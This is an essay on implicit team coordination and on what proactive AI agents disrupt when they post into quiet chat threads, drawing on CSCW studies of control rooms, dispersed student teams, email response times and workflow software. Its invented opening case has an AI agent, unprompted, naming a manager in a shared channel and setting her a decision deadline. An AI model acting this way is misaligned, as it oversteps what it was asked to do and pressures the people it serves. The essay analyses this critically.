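# What AI Agents Disrupt When They Step into Team Coordination Unprompted

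## How teams coordinate without saying so

Team members coordinate by fitting their work together so that tasks happen in a workable order and nobody drops or duplicates one. They do much of this without saying so, by watching what colleagues are busy with, guessing what they will need next, and interpreting late or missing replies. AI agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions, now work inside team chats, shared documents and bug trackers. Recent examples are Google's Team Agent and Anthropic's Claude Tag. Some agents can post or message people without being asked, including when a conversation has gone quiet. Whether such a message helps depends largely on why the conversation went quiet, which team members often know but have never written down.

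In an invented case, Tom, an office manager, proposes in his team's chat on Monday that the company change its cleaning contractor. Ruth, who decides on contracts, reads the message and does not reply. She is waiting for the present contractor's new price, due the following week, and does not want to put an opinion in writing before then. Tom has worked with her for years and takes her silence to mean "not yet". On Thursday an AI agent that follows the channel posts that the proposal has had no response for three days and that Ruth is responsible, and asks her to confirm a decision by Friday. The message is accurate, but Ruth must now approve a change she has not decided on, reject one she may want, or explain to the whole channel a negotiation she had meant to keep out of it.

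Software makers met versions of this problem decades before AI agents. Computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), the study of how people work together and how technology changes that work, got its name in 1984. In *Technology and social interaction*, Heath, Knoblauch and Luff (2000) trace the interest in ordinary workplaces partly to expensive failures. The London Stock Exchange cancelled TAURUS, a system meant to replace paper trading, after its development had cost an estimated £400 million. A computer-aided dispatch system threw the London Ambulance Service into chaos until staff went back to paper. The official inquiry into the ambulance failure criticized an assumption common among managers and engineers, that working practices would adapt to new technology on their own. Sociologists went into workplaces to study those practices.

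### Four terms that overlap

Implicit coordination means adjusting one's work to what colleagues are doing or will need, without an explicit request or plan. *Clarifying the muddy concept of home healthcare coordination*, a theoretical framework, explains it partly through shared mental models. People with similar knowledge of the work and the team can predict what information and resources their colleagues will need. For example, a nurse who knows that a colleague changes a patient's dressing on Tuesdays might leave the supplies out on Monday without being asked.

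Articulation work is the extra work of fitting separate people's tasks together, such as sequencing, handing over and checking. The term comes from the sociologist Anselm Strauss. In *Creating Sociological Awareness*, he calls the whole set of tasks that a piece of work involves the arc of work. Somebody has to arrange those tasks and the relations between tasks and people, often in complicated ways. Strauss calls this arranging "a supra-type of work", meaning work on top of the work. Kjeld Schmidt and Liam Bannon made the idea central to their account of CSCW in 1992. *taking cscw seriously*, a newsletter's summary of their article, draws the lesson for anyone selling project management software that a system can support articulation work but cannot replace it. That lesson needs testing again, because an AI agent that reads a thread and writes to the people in it attempts some articulation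 work itself, which office software in 1992 could hardly do.

Awareness is knowing what colleagues are doing by seeing or overhearing it, without being told. *Awareness and Coordination in Shared Workspaces* (Dourish and Bellotti, 1992) describes it as an understanding of other people's activities that gives a context for one's own. The paper distinguishes the character of an activity (someone is revising the plan) from its content (the words that person is changing). Dourish and Bellotti studied four groups of three designers, who sat in separate places with an audio or video link and wrote in a shared text editor called ShrEdit. Each group had 90 minutes to design an unstaffed post office. The editor had no assigned roles or progress reports. Designers saw each other's text as it appeared, and often one would stop typing to watch the others, which could lead to a discussion or a new division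 of the work.

The editor did not show other people's cursors, so the designers had to ask about what they couldn't see, and in one exchange a designer asks another what that person is doing. The groups also talked for much of the session, so the study cannot isolate the effect of seeing the shared text. It does show that people who can see each other's work use what they see to divide tasks, change roles and avoid duplication, without a formal procedure.

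In 2002, Schmidt complained that researchers used the word "awareness" for anything from general knowledge to instant messages, and often didn't say what people were aware of. According to *The Problem with 'Awareness'*, a summary on the academic-paper wiki AcaWiki, he wanted the field to study how people display their own work and monitor each other's, and how these two activities become attuned. This correction is useful because awareness in this sense depends on one person noticing something and another making it noticeable.

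Mutual knowledge is what team members know and also know that the others know. It is a stricter condition than a shared mental model, because two people can understand the work the same way without either realizing that the other does.

One ordinary situation can contain all four. Suppose Anna and Ben share a budget spreadsheet. Ben sees Anna's cursor moving through the travel figures, which is awareness. He holds back his own changes until she has finished, which is implicit coordination. Both know that the finance director wants the file on Friday, and each knows that the other knows, so neither mentions it. This is mutual knowledge. They do articulation work when they settle who edits first, pass the file over and check that the totals still agree, whether in a meeting or by watching each other's cursors. If Ben wrongly thought Anna had missed the deadline notice, he would send her an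 unnecessary reminder, even though both already knew the right date.

### The London Underground control rooms

One of the field's formative studies shows how far people can coordinate without saying so. Christian Heath and Paul Luff, at King's College London, studied the Line Control Rooms of the London Underground and published their accounts in 1991 and 1992. According to *Collaborative Activity and Technological Design*, AcaWiki's summary of the 1991 paper, they observed and interviewed staff in the Bakerloo line control room and made audio and video recordings. A controller there ran the train service, mostly by managing the gaps between trains, and an information assistant made announcements to passengers.

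The two jobs were formally separate, but neither could proceed without the other, and there was seldom time to talk. Heath and colleagues give the example of a suspect package at a station. Staff may have to evacuate passengers, empty trains, cut off a section of the line and reschedule both traffic and crews, with each person on the radio or telephone to someone different. They cannot stop to tell each other what they are doing, when and with whom, but their accounts of what is happening have to match because drivers and passengers will act on them.

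Several things in the room made this possible. The controller and the assistant could both see the platforms on closed-circuit television and the fixed line diagram, a strip of lights that showed the trains' progress. They worked from the same paper timetable, on which staff penciled temporary changes during disruptions. The assistant could also hear the controller's half of a call to a driver and see where the controller was looking.

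During a delay, the controller typically saw a gap opening on the diagram and called a driver. While the controller was still speaking, the assistant listened, looked at the same diagram, and worked out what the instruction would mean for people waiting on the platforms. The assistant then made an announcement almost immediately, without being asked. In *Control Rooms*, an account of this research, Martin stresses that the controller helped throughout, by phrasing parts of a call so that the assistant would catch them or by looking pointedly at the diagram. Similarly, a controller revising the timetable muttered the new numbers, addressing nobody, which let the assistant know how the service was about to change.

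They also corrected each other quietly. In one episode that AcaWiki relates, the controller was on the telephone and paying no attention to a crisis on the line. The assistant glanced rapidly back and forth between the line diagram and a monitor to try to draw the controller's eye to the problem, while leaving the controller to handle it. A spoken warning would have been quicker to understand, but it would have interrupted the call and crossed a boundary between their roles that colleagues took care to respect.

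Staying silent in such a room was a mark of competence. An assistant who had to ask whether to make an announcement would have distracted the controller at the worst moment and shown that he or she had not been following. Schmidt (1998) argues more generally that people who work together disclose what their colleagues need and hold back the rest, partly to avoid complicating those colleagues' work. He considers knowing "what to make publicly visible and what not" a crucial part of doing any cooperative job well. *Configuring Awareness* (Heath, Svensson and colleagues, 2002) later gave examples from several other workplaces in which people unobtrusively drew others' attention to selected parts of their own activity.

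The room was full of muttering, half-heard calls and meaningful looks, which made explicit requests unnecessary. According to AcaWiki, Heath and Luff thought staff could make sense of each other's cues only because they also knew the "natural history of the day", meaning the delays and changes that had led up to the present. A stranger who could see every screen would still have missed much of what was going on. Heath and Luff also warned that giving each person a separate display would weaken awareness, since colleagues could no longer follow one another's glances at a shared one.

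The study is a limited guide to offices. It describes how experienced staff coordinated, but does not measure how often their quiet methods failed or whether more talk would have prevented mistakes. The staff also sat within earshot of each other and shared a timetable that showed everyone what good service looked like. Few office teams have either advantage, and a team that works through a chat channel loses most of the muttering and all of the glances. When someone doesn't reply in the channel, teammates can't see or hear the surroundings that would have explained why.

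Martin describes ambulance control rooms where a dispatcher with little to do could look at a neighbor's workload and offer help without being asked. The dispatcher had already seen how busy the neighbor was and knew the work, and the neighbor could turn the offer down. Objecting to AI agents only because they act unprompted would mean objecting to that dispatcher too. The more telling difference is what the helper knows before stepping in.

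### Accountability, predictability and common understanding

Control rooms are unusual, but research on organizations explains more generally what unspoken coordination needs. In a 2009 review of some thirty years of research on coordination, Gerardo Okhuysen and Beth Bechky held that people have to coordinate their work whatever the formal design of their organization, a view quoted in Bechky and Chung (2017). They found five mechanisms people use to do this: plans and rules, objects and representations, roles, routines, and proximity.

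*Towards successful coordination of electronic health record based-referrals* illustrates these coordination mechanisms with one doctor referring a patient to another. A rule determines who may request the referral, and a template gives both doctors a common object to work from. A role determines who follows up with the patient. A routine notifies the doctor who ordered a test when the result is ready. Proximity depends on whether the two doctors work in the same building.

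These mechanisms can often substitute for one another. Two people on different continents, for example, may need more written rules than two people at adjoining desks. *Developing and validating a comprehensive measure of coordination* (Amspoker, Lester and colleagues, 2022) summarizes the argument that the mechanisms, taken together, need to produce three conditions. Accountability means knowing who is responsible for what. Predictability means knowing what tasks are involved and when they happen. Common understanding means sharing a view of the whole process and of how each person's work fits into it.

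*Linking clinician interaction and coordination to clinical performance in Patient-Aligned Care Teams* (Hysong, Thomas and colleagues, 2016) describes how a clinic screens patients for tobacco use in eight steps involving a nurse, a physician and a clerk. Each of them needs to know whose task is whose, what order the tasks come in, and how each task helps the patient stop smoking. If it is unclear who should discuss the patient's preferences, coordination can break down at that step. A comparable process for colorectal cancer can involve 25 steps and eight people, so there are many more points where an unspoken expectation can fail.

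The same conditions explain when silence can carry meaning. Tom could read Ruth's silence because he knew the decision was hers, knew roughly how long she takes over contracts, and understood her reluctance to commit herself in writing. The agent had her name and the date of the last message, which gave it accountability and very little else. *A Systems‐Based Approach for Analyzing Interorganizational Coordination Within Port Risk Control Structures*, which applies the three conditions to ports, counts consistent interpretation of signals as part of common understanding. A missing reply is a signal that two parties can easily interpret differently.

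Amspoker and colleagues surveyed primary care teams at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which had about four members each and clearly defined roles. Of the 676 people in the final sample, drawn from 212 teams, about 22 percent did not agree that everyone on their team was on the same page about who should do what and when. This figure is a rough guide at best, because it comes from self-reports and fewer than a quarter of the invited teams returned enough answers to count. Still, it suggests that even small, settled teams may lack a common understanding.

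The researchers could not test their questions on predictability because answers varied so little between teams. They attribute this to the standardized procedures of primary care and to national rules, such as the requirement to release test results to patients within seven days. Where such a rule exists, a missed deadline means much the same to everybody, and an agent needs little insight into the team to send a reminder on the eighth day. Ruth's decision had no such deadline until the agent proposed one.

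### What a signal or a silence can do for a team

A coordination function is something that a signal or a silence does for a team. Six of them come up often in office work:

- Showing that someone has taken a matter on: an engineer puts her name on a bug report and posts nothing more until she has a fix.
- Calling for help: an analyst who always answers clients within the hour leaves a question untouched all afternoon, and a colleague goes over to see what is wrong.
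- Leaving a decision open: a manager does not respond to a hiring proposal until she has seen next quarter's budget.
- Declining without saying no: a designer lets a colleague's idea for a new logo drop, and the colleague does not bring it up again.
- Signalling priority and pace: a team leader answers questions about the product launch in minutes and leaves those about the summer party until Friday.
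- Keeping unfinished work out of view: an accountant holds a draft forecast in a private folder until he has checked the figures.

Control rooms offer good parallels for some of these. Air traffic controllers kept the details of each flight on a paper strip in a rack that everyone could see. Martin notes that they set a problem strip at an angle so it stuck out, which marked it as urgent and invited others to look. The information assistant learned from an overheard radio call that the controller had taken on a delay. Evidence for keeping unfinished work out of view is more mixed. Schmidt's argument supports it, but the designers whom Dourish and Bellotti watched hardly used the private windows in their editor. The researchers suspect that this may be partly because the designers were under pressure to produce joint work in a short experiment. One group gave each member a window that the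 others could read but had agreed not to write in, so half-formed work was visible and everyone understood whose it was.

People can use silence to leave a decision open or to refuse politely when the work allows them to let a matter rest. Control rooms offer few examples because staff must respond to a gap between trains within minutes. These two uses of silence are also the easiest to undermine by asking about them. Asking an engineer whether she has taken on a bug wastes only a minute of her time, but asking a designer about an idea she has let drop can force her to say publicly that she dislikes it, which she had stayed silent to avoid. One unanswered message may serve several functions at once, and colleagues in different places may not agree on which.

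### Answering, reminding and stepping in

Office software can enter a quiet thread in different ways, depending on who decides that the quiet has lasted long enough. A tool that answers questions does nothing until a person asks one. Ruth might ask for a summary of Tom's proposal, read it, and leave the thread as quiet as before. A tool that sends reminders on request acts later, but a person still chooses when. Ruth might set a reminder for the day after the contractor's price is due, a date she picks based on what she knows about the negotiation. Tom might set one for himself for when he thinks a nudge would be welcome.

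A proactive agent can decide by itself to post, message people or act. It has to judge whether the missing reply is a problem, whom to approach, in front of whom and how soon. The information assistant made these judgments using the diagram, the overheard calls and the history of the day. Software that sends a prompt whenever an item has been inactive for a fixed number of days falls between a requested reminder and a proactive agent. A person chose the rule, but nobody considers the individual case before the message goes out.

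In 1992, Dourish and Bellotti raised objections to systems that rely on explicit reports to keep people informed, and these objections apply well to automated follow-ups. The writer does the work of reporting, while the rest of the group gets the benefit. The sender also has to guess what the recipients need, and sends the report when it suits the sender, whatever the recipients are doing. An agent can write the follow-up, but if it asks for a status update, somebody still has to write that. The agent also has to guess what is relevant and when to send it, and it may have less information about the work than a colleague would.

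They preferred information that collects in the shared document as a by-product of the work, where people can look at it when they need it. Change bars in a margin, for example, show a returning colleague which passages have been altered and interrupt nobody. An agent could in principle do the same by keeping a list of open matters for Ruth and Tom to consult. It would then support awareness without requiring either of them to explain a silence. The drawback is that a matter everyone really has forgotten may stay forgotten if nobody looks at the list.

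The case for agents that speak up therefore depends on whether they can tell neglect from deliberate waiting. *Harder Than the Task* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, lists waiting among the things that the structure of work requires of people, along with setting priorities, managing hand-offs and escalating matters to whoever has the authority. On that view, Ruth was doing part of her job during the three days when nothing appeared in the channel.

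## What silence meant in thirteen dispersed teams

Colleagues who share an office can often see why someone has not replied. Catherine Durnell Cramton's *The Mutual Knowledge Problem and Its Consequences for Dispersed Collaboration* (2001) examines teams whose members lacked that information. Each team had six graduate students: two at George Mason University in Virginia, two at Texas Christian University, and two at a university in Canada, Australia or Portugal. The teams had seven weeks to think of a business that would use the internet, write a plan for it, and produce either a presentation for investors or an online storefront. They worked mainly by email, with some online chats and an electronic voting tool.

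Cramton, who taught at George Mason, analyzed the 13 of the project's 45 teams that included her students. She had 1,649 emails, printouts of most of the chats, grades from two instructors, and 26 papers in which students examined important events in their teams. By comparing the emails that students at the two American universities handed in, she could establish almost completely who had written what to whom. She then worked out which messages each person had received by the time of each conflict or confusion, which nobody in the teams could have done at the time.

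She found five ways in which the teams failed to establish mutual knowledge, and judged how serious each one was in every team.

| Failure | Example | Teams with serious trouble | Teams with some trouble | Teams with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not passing on or remembering facts about people's situations | One university graded students on using chat tools and another did not, so their students argued over whether to hold chats | 7 | 3 | 3 |
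| Information reaching only part of the team | A member mistyped an address | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Disagreeing about which part of a message matters | A member put a request in a postscript, and the reader later insisted he had never heard of it | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Getting information at different speeds | Some members could read email at any hour, others only on campus | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Not knowing what a silence meant | Members took a lack of objections for consent | 6 | 7 | 0 |

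Uneven information did more serious damage, but silence was the only one of the five that troubled every team. Over the seven weeks, a member's silence had at one time or another meant that he or she:

- agreed
- strongly disagreed
- did not mind either way
- was out of town
- was having technical problems
- did not know how to raise a sensitive issue
- was busy with other things
- had not noticed the question
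- had not realized that the sender wanted an answer.

Some of these silences were useful to the team. A member who agreed and wrote nothing spared five people an email, and one who held back on a sensitive issue may have avoided conflict for a while. Others, such as a failed connection, were accidents. A reminder would have helped in the last two cases on the list, but not when a member was traveling. Cramton does not count how often each meaning occurred, so we cannot tell from the list which one a waiting colleague should have assumed.

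### From a lost greeting to a "cheap excuse"

In Team 11, the two Portuguese members were the first to write to the group, but they got two of the addresses wrong. One of the George Mason students found the message in her inbox five days later. By then the Americans at both universities were complaining that they had heard nothing from Portugal. Cramton found no sign that the student ever forwarded the message. The Portuguese believed they had introduced themselves to everyone and were probably wondering why nobody answered.

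Then Lisa, one of the Portuguese members, suggested a business idea. The Americans discussed it by email without copying her in and agreed that it was creative but too complex for the time they had. Lisa saw only the vote, which her idea lost. When members began volunteering to write parts of the plan, the Portuguese offered nothing. The Americans took this as consent to the chosen idea, then began to wonder, and eventually asked. The Portuguese replied that they were still there, "but you had decided everything", and that they knew nothing about the business the team had picked.

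Relations did not recover. One member later dismissed an explanation from Portugal as "a cheap excuse". Members at two of the sites began planning to finish the project as a group of four and discussed leaving the other two members' names off it. The team still earned grades of 96 and 86, so an instructor who saw only the finished work would have had little reason to suspect the conflict. Hostile coalitions formed in seven of the 13 teams. The information problems seemed to hurt relationships more than the work, as Cramton found no obvious link between particular problems and grades.

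### Why people blamed each other

The blame in Team 11 could arise without anyone being lazy or hostile. Cramton explains it through research on attribution, which is how people account for the causes of behavior. People tend to attribute someone's behavior to character when they know little about that person's circumstances. The Americans knew about their own exams and deadlines but very little about those of their teammates in Portugal. People also attribute more to character when they have a lot to keep in mind, and members of these teams had to keep track of three sites, different schedules, and who had received which message.

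Cramton cites experiments by the psychologist Rolv Blakar and his colleagues that isolate the mistake. One family member described a route on a city map so that another could follow it on a second map, and neither knew that the maps differed. Some participants began to question the maps, but others blamed the explanation or the person giving it, which brought them no closer to finding the fault. Similarly, a team that argues about who is committed to the project is unlikely to check its mailing list for errors.

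Waiting made things worse because people had more time to suspect each other but no new facts. In Team 21, the Americans thought the time difference with Portugal was six hours when it was five. Over two weeks, the Portuguese turned up on time for four scheduled chats and found nobody there. One member blamed his partners' missed meetings and unanswered emails on "unwillingness to work".

Learning the facts did not always end the blame. Paul, in Team 30, had a mailing list that left out his teammate Don and included a stranger from another team, who never told him. Paul thought he had sent six emails to the whole group. He spent several hours comparing chat rooms and proposed one, but within hours Don suggested another, as if Paul had not written. Paul then sent Don a note to check his address, and Don did not answer. As far as Don could tell, Paul had contributed nothing for weeks and had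 finally written to ask if he had the right address. Paul found the error, corrected his list and offered to send Don the old messages, but in his paper at the end of the project he still described the affair as a power struggle.

Asking people to explain their silence would not always have helped, because their memories were unreliable. Anna, in Team 18, went silent for three days during her spring break and believed she had warned the others by email, but Cramton could not find the message. Anna also recalled later that she had invited her teammates to a chat to clear up their misunderstandings, but her email was mostly about the project's home page, and the chat never took place.

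The same kind of accident did no lasting harm in Team 26. Because of wrong email addresses, the two George Mason students never received an idea that four members voted for, and a proposal from George Mason bounced. Both students were irritated, but one wrote that some confusion was to be expected at first in a team that relied on email, attributing the problem to the situation. The team exchanged only 65 emails, formed no hostile coalitions, and had the second-highest average grade of the 13.

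These were students on a short project who had no videoconferences and little expectation of working together again, so they had less reason than most colleagues to be patient. Cramton had no comparison group working in one place, and she was the main judge of what the emails meant. The nearly complete email record partly offsets this, because she could check students' accounts against what they had sent. The study is much better evidence of how a silence can turn into a judgment about a person than of how often that happens at work.

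### Why a missing reply means anything

Once someone has asked a question, an answer is due. If none comes, people notice and look for a reason, though they don't notice the countless other things left unsaid every hour. Emanuel Schegloff, one of the founders of conversation analysis (the close study of recorded talk), called this principle conditional relevance.

Whether someone owes an answer depends on whether the speaker singled them out. *Pauses and Response Latencies* (Kalman, Ravid and colleagues, 2006) quotes the rules for conversation that Schegloff worked out with Harvey Sacks and Gail Jefferson. If a speaker picks the next person to talk, that person has the right and the duty to do so. If the speaker picks nobody, anyone may talk but nobody has to. The paper proposes much the same rules for email. If the sender singles out a recipient, that recipient should reply as soon as is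 practicable. Otherwise, each recipient may choose whether to reply.

Cramton's students repeatedly encountered this distinction without noticing it. A member of Team 5 used to ask the whole group for "any thoughts", expected everyone to answer, and felt that those who didn't were letting the team down, although by the rules of conversation the question obliged nobody to reply. A member of Team 17 remarked that everyone ended their emails by hoping to hear from the others soon, and wondered who was then responsible for writing.

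An automated follow-up can change who is expected to answer. Tom put his proposal about the cleaning contractor to the whole channel, so Ruth could leave it unanswered without her silence standing out. When the agent named her and asked for a decision, everyone could see that she was now expected to reply. The agent's message appeared to report a missing answer, but it had done much to create the expectation that she would give one.

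The timing of a reply matters, as does its absence. Analysts of recorded talk have found that people generally accept an invitation promptly and are more likely to hesitate before refusing one. Listeners use such pauses to anticipate a refusal. If Maya asks Leo to cover her shift and he pauses for a second, she may add "or I could ask Sam" before he speaks, which spares them both a refusal. A pause is only weak evidence, since Leo may just be trying to remember his schedule, but Maya can usually tell the difference face to face.

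Written messages allow longer pauses, but people still read meaning into them. Avrahami (2008) suggests that instant messaging users may have fine-grained expectations about when a reply should arrive and may draw unwelcome conclusions if it is late. *Online Pauses and Silence*, by Kalman and Rafaeli, cites the linguist Deborah Tannen's view that a pause becomes silence when it lasts longer than expected or comes in an unexpected place. By this definition, two people with different expectations can disagree about whether anyone has been silent.

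### How long people wait, and how long they think they should

Kalman and colleagues measured how long people took to reply in more than 170,000 cases: 15,815 emails by employees of the energy company Enron, 115,416 posts in university course forums, and 40,072 responses on Google Answers, a website where people paid to have questions answered. The average reply took 28.76 hours at Enron, 23.52 hours in the forums and 1.58 hours on Google Answers. In all three, at least 80 percent of replies arrived within the average time, and at least 97 percent within ten times the average. A few very late replies pulled the average up. The number of replies fell roughly as a power of the delay, and at Enron it dropped to about a quarter each time the delay doubled.

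The researchers use this pattern to define online silence as no reply after ten times the average delay, or about 12 days at Enron. They put the chance that no reply will come after that at better than 95 percent. This is too confident as a general rule, because they left out messages that never got a reply. Suppose people eventually answer 900 out of 1,000 messages, and 27 of those answers (3 percent) arrive after the threshold. At the threshold, 127 messages are unanswered, and 27 of them, or about one in five, will still get a reply. If people answer only 500 of the 1,000, and 3 percent of those answers are again late, then 15 of the 515 unanswered messages, or about 3 percent, will still get a reply. A long wait is therefore a better sign that no answer is coming in a group that ignores a lot of its messages.

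Ruth's three days are two and a half times the Enron average, well short of silence by this definition. Office chat usually moves faster than corporate email did around 2000, so the 12-day threshold shouldn't be applied to it. The researchers intended the threshold to vary with the setting, and warn that it doesn't apply to someone just back from a two-week holiday. Even a well-chosen threshold would estimate only whether a reply is still likely, and wouldn't rule out any of the nine meanings of silence that Cramton found.

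People judge each other by these delays anyway. Kalman and Rafaeli asked 55 MBA students in Israel, average age 36, to imagine assessing a job candidate. Some read that he had impressed them at interview, and others that he had not. In the scenario, they then emailed him a simple question about a past job, and he replied after a day, replied after two weeks, or had not replied after a month. Among participants who gave a clear opinion, 57 percent would recommend him if he replied after a day, and 19 percent if he had not replied after a month.

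The effect of silence depended on what participants already thought of Rafi. When he had made a good impression, silence lowered his overall evaluation from 5.27 to 3.44 on a seven-point scale. When he had made a bad one, a late or missing reply did not surprise participants and made no significant difference to his evaluation. Kalman and Rafaeli also describe experiments by Sheldon, Thomas-Hunt and Proell in which people judged the same delay less harshly when it came from a high-status partner. All of these participants hardly knew the people they were judging, whereas Tom knew Ruth well.

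People who receive messages can also be mistaken, by overestimating how quickly the sender expects an answer. *You Don't Need to Answer Right Away!* (Giurge and Bohns, 2021) reports eight preregistered experiments with 4,004 participants in total. In one, more than 700 public employees in Spain thought about non-urgent emails that they had either received or sent outside working hours. On a seven-point scale of how strongly the sender expected an immediate answer, receivers averaged 3.64 and senders 2.63. Receivers who thought senders wanted faster answers also tended to report more stress.

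The results for working hours are less consistent. One experiment found a similar gap during and outside office hours, another found a smaller, borderline gap during office hours, and a third found no gap during office hours. In the third experiment, some of the emails ended with a note that the matter was not urgent. All participants already knew this, yet outside working hours the note still reduced the pressure that receivers felt. These experiments compared separate groups of people who recalled or imagined emails, so they do not show senders and receivers disagreeing about the same message. They suggest that a reminder from software could easily mislead, because the recipient may assume that a colleague is impatient when the colleague has not thought about the matter.

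Silence in a dispersed team is not always a problem that needs fixing. In *The sound of silence*, Panteli and Fineman (2005) drew on existing studies of virtual teams, without new measurements, and argued that silence is part of working this way and does not always harm performance or relationships. According to Kalman and Rafaeli, they also found that remote colleagues tend to interpret silence too harshly and are easily frustrated when nobody explains it quickly. A silence that is harmless in itself can therefore still do damage because of how people interpret it.

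### Rules that fix the meaning in advance

Some groups avoid the guesswork by agreeing beforehand what silence will mean. The Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit whose volunteers write free software, uses a method called lazy consensus, or "silence gives assent". It tells newcomers to state their plan, such as a correction to some code, on a public mailing list, wait for what is usually 72 hours, and go ahead if nobody objects. Apache Airavata's *Lazy Consensus*, a guide from one of the foundation's projects, explains that 72 hours allows for different time zones and people's other commitments.

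The method adapts a custom from meetings. Apache Software Foundation's *how apache projects use consensus* describes a face-to-face meeting where a moderator asks whether the group has reached consensus, and silence means yes. Everyone in the room has heard the question and can speak up, but on a mailing list nobody can tell who has read it, so the volunteers need either a stated plan and a waiting period or an explicit vote.

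Diplomats use a similar device called the silence procedure. A chair circulates a draft to the member states with a deadline, and the text counts as adopted unless a state "breaks silence" by objecting in time. The United Nations General Assembly adopted the procedure in March 2020, when the pandemic made it hard to meet in person, and allowed at least 72 hours for objections.

People can rely on silence under these rules because they know exactly what the proposal is, who has received it and when objections are due, and because objecting is easy. Team 11 met none of these conditions when the Americans took the Portuguese members' silence for consent. The Portuguese did not understand the chosen idea, had never received some of the discussion, and had no deadline for objecting. To object, they would also have had to reopen a vote they had just lost, with people who seemed to have been ignoring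 them.

At Apache, an objection takes one email, although a veto on a code change needs a technical reason. Mistakes are also easy to undo, because the version control software, which the Apache Software Foundation describes as a "time machine", keeps earlier versions of the code. If a programmer wrongly assumes consent, the others can complain later and restore the earlier code. The foundation does not rely on silence for decisions that are harder to undo. To release a new version of a program, at least three members of the project's management committee must vote in favor, and votes in favor must outnumber votes against. Even the person managing the release has to vote explicitly to be counted. Projects that require review before new code goes in also cannot use lazy consensus for code changes.

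These rules settle what a group may do after a silence, but they don't reveal what the silent person thinks. Someone who missed the email, was on holiday or found the subject too awkward counts as consenting, just like someone who liked the plan. *Lazy consensus*, a description of the method by MEDLab at the University of Colorado Boulder, lists as one weakness that the method gives some participants' voices more weight than others'. One likely reason is that people with little spare time see fewer proposals before the 72 hours are up. In diplomacy, a small delegation may face a deadline before its capital has sent instructions, and a single state can stop a draft that most others would have voted for.

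An office team could adopt a rule of this kind for small, reversible decisions. The agent that wrote to Ruth gave her a deadline without such a rule in place, so if she let Friday pass, Tom would still not know whether the company had approved the new contractor, turned it down, or was waiting for a price.

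## Two workflow systems that made people declare each step

Apache's volunteers agree in advance what silence will mean. Two workflow systems of the 1980s and 1990s went further and asked people to declare each step, so that others could look up who owed what to whom. A workflow system is software that orders or records the steps of a piece of work. The Coordinator was an email program for offices, and PF2 tracked jobs through the print rooms of a British company. Researchers argued over The Coordinator mostly in theory, while the print rooms provide a detailed example of how a record can differ from the work it describes.

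### A request with three dates

Action Technologies sold The Coordinator for office PCs. Its design was based on speech act theory, which the computer scientist Terry Winograd and the company's Fernando Flores had adapted. The philosopher J. L. Austin had pointed out that some utterances are actions. For example, a registrar who says "I pronounce you husband and wife" marries the couple by saying it. Winograd and Flores focused mainly on requests and promises, because people coordinate work largely by asking for things and committing to do them.

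As Winograd (1987) explains in *A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work*, users began a new message by choosing its type from a menu, such as a request or an offer. For a request, they could then set dates for a response, for completing the work and for an alert. The program relied on the type and dates and left the text for people to interpret, since a message might just say "Noon?" between two people who often had lunch together.

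Flores, Graves and colleagues (1988), in *Computer Systems and the Design of Organizational Interaction*, give the example of somebody who needs a financial report for a Thursday meeting. The response date has to leave enough time to find the figures elsewhere if the answer is no. Suppose Nadia sends this request to Owen and asks for an answer by Monday. The exchange might go like this:

| What happens | What The Coordinator records | Who has to act next |
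|---|---|---|
| Nadia asks for the report | A request | Owen, by Monday |
| Owen agrees | A promise | Owen, by Thursday |
| Owen sends the report | A report of completion | Nadia |
| Nadia finds a page missing and says so | A refusal of that report | Owen |
| Owen sends the full version | A report of completion | Nadia |
| Nadia accepts it | Satisfaction, which closes the conversation | Nobody |

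Owen's menu changed as the exchange went on. At first he could promise, decline or make a counter-offer. Once he had promised, he could no longer decline, but he could cancel and, if he wanted, make a new promise. Choosing "Promise" produced the sentence "I promise to do as you request", which he could edit or send unchanged.

If Owen did not answer, the conversation stayed open. Nadia could find it under "Missing other's response", and Owen under "Missing my response". Each had to open the list to see it, so Nadia still decided whether to chase him. Owen could also choose "Commit-to-commit" and name a date by which he would say yes or no. Ruth could have used something like this to put off the question of the cleaning contractor without giving an opinion, but she would have had to announce a delay that Tom already understood.

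The theory allowed for silence more than the menus did. Winograd accepts that silence can stand for an act, and that people may assume satisfaction when nobody complains. Flores and colleagues say that in some settings a silence both people recognize can be a promise. The program could not detect any of this. If Owen handed Nadia the report in the corridor and she thanked him, the conversation stayed open in the program until they recorded the outcome.

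### Suchman's objection and Winograd's reply

Lucy Suchman, a researcher at Xerox, attacked this approach in *Do Categories Have Politics?* (1993; revised journal version 1994). She objected in part that the Coordinator treated a request as something the sender intends and then labels. Analysts of recorded talk had found that speakers adjust what they mean as they go, in response to their listeners. For example, someone might remark that the office looks dirty and learn only from the reaction whether this was a request.

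The designers, Flores and colleagues, had already conceded some of this. They wrote that users could not leave it unclear whether a message was a request, and found it hard to make a tentative suggestion to see how others took it. Users could send a "Free-form" message with no formal status, but because there was also a request button, choosing anything else could imply that the sender was not asking for anything. Tom's proposal was between a suggestion and a request, which made it easier for Ruth to leave it alone.

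Suchman's larger concern was power. She argued that people use categories to control others, and that others resist by inventing their own. She borrowed the sociologist Harvey Sacks's example of teenagers who called themselves "hotrodders" and set their own standards for who counted as one. The Coordinator, by contrast, gave staff categories chosen by its designers, and kept a record that colleagues could use to call each other to account. Suchman called such systems "technologies of accountability" and compared them to a bookkeeper's ledger.

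Winograd (1994), in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, accepted the comparison and used it in his defense. His grandfather had run a small business out of his pocket, paying for purchases from it and putting customers' money into it. This worked with an employee or two. As the business grew, his grandfather needed to know how much money had come in and for what, and the tax authorities would not rely on his memory. Winograd argued that people who meet every day can likewise rely on informal understandings about their commitments, but an organization with 10,000 employees around the world needs categories that strangers can share.

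The analogy is persuasive about size but weaker about what the record contains. A bookkeeper can check a ledger against a bank balance, but a list of open requests has no equivalent check. When a request has no recorded reply, often only the people involved know whether they have quietly dropped it.

Winograd conceded that explicit records suit some situations better than others, and that the people whose work they represent need to help design them. He also called it dangerous to believe that any representation captures what is meaningful to people. In 1987 he had described an example from a Norwegian hospital ward, where nurses met to compare their medication papers. One day this took nearly four hours, mostly because of interruptions and waiting for papers. The nurses spent no more than 30 minutes on the paperwork, and most of that was conversation, such as reminding each other of a forgotten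 test or asking why a medicine had not arrived. Winograd warned that automating the review could take away the nurses' chance to have these conversations. He also noted that nurses had a reason to leave mistakes out of the record, since patients could sue them.

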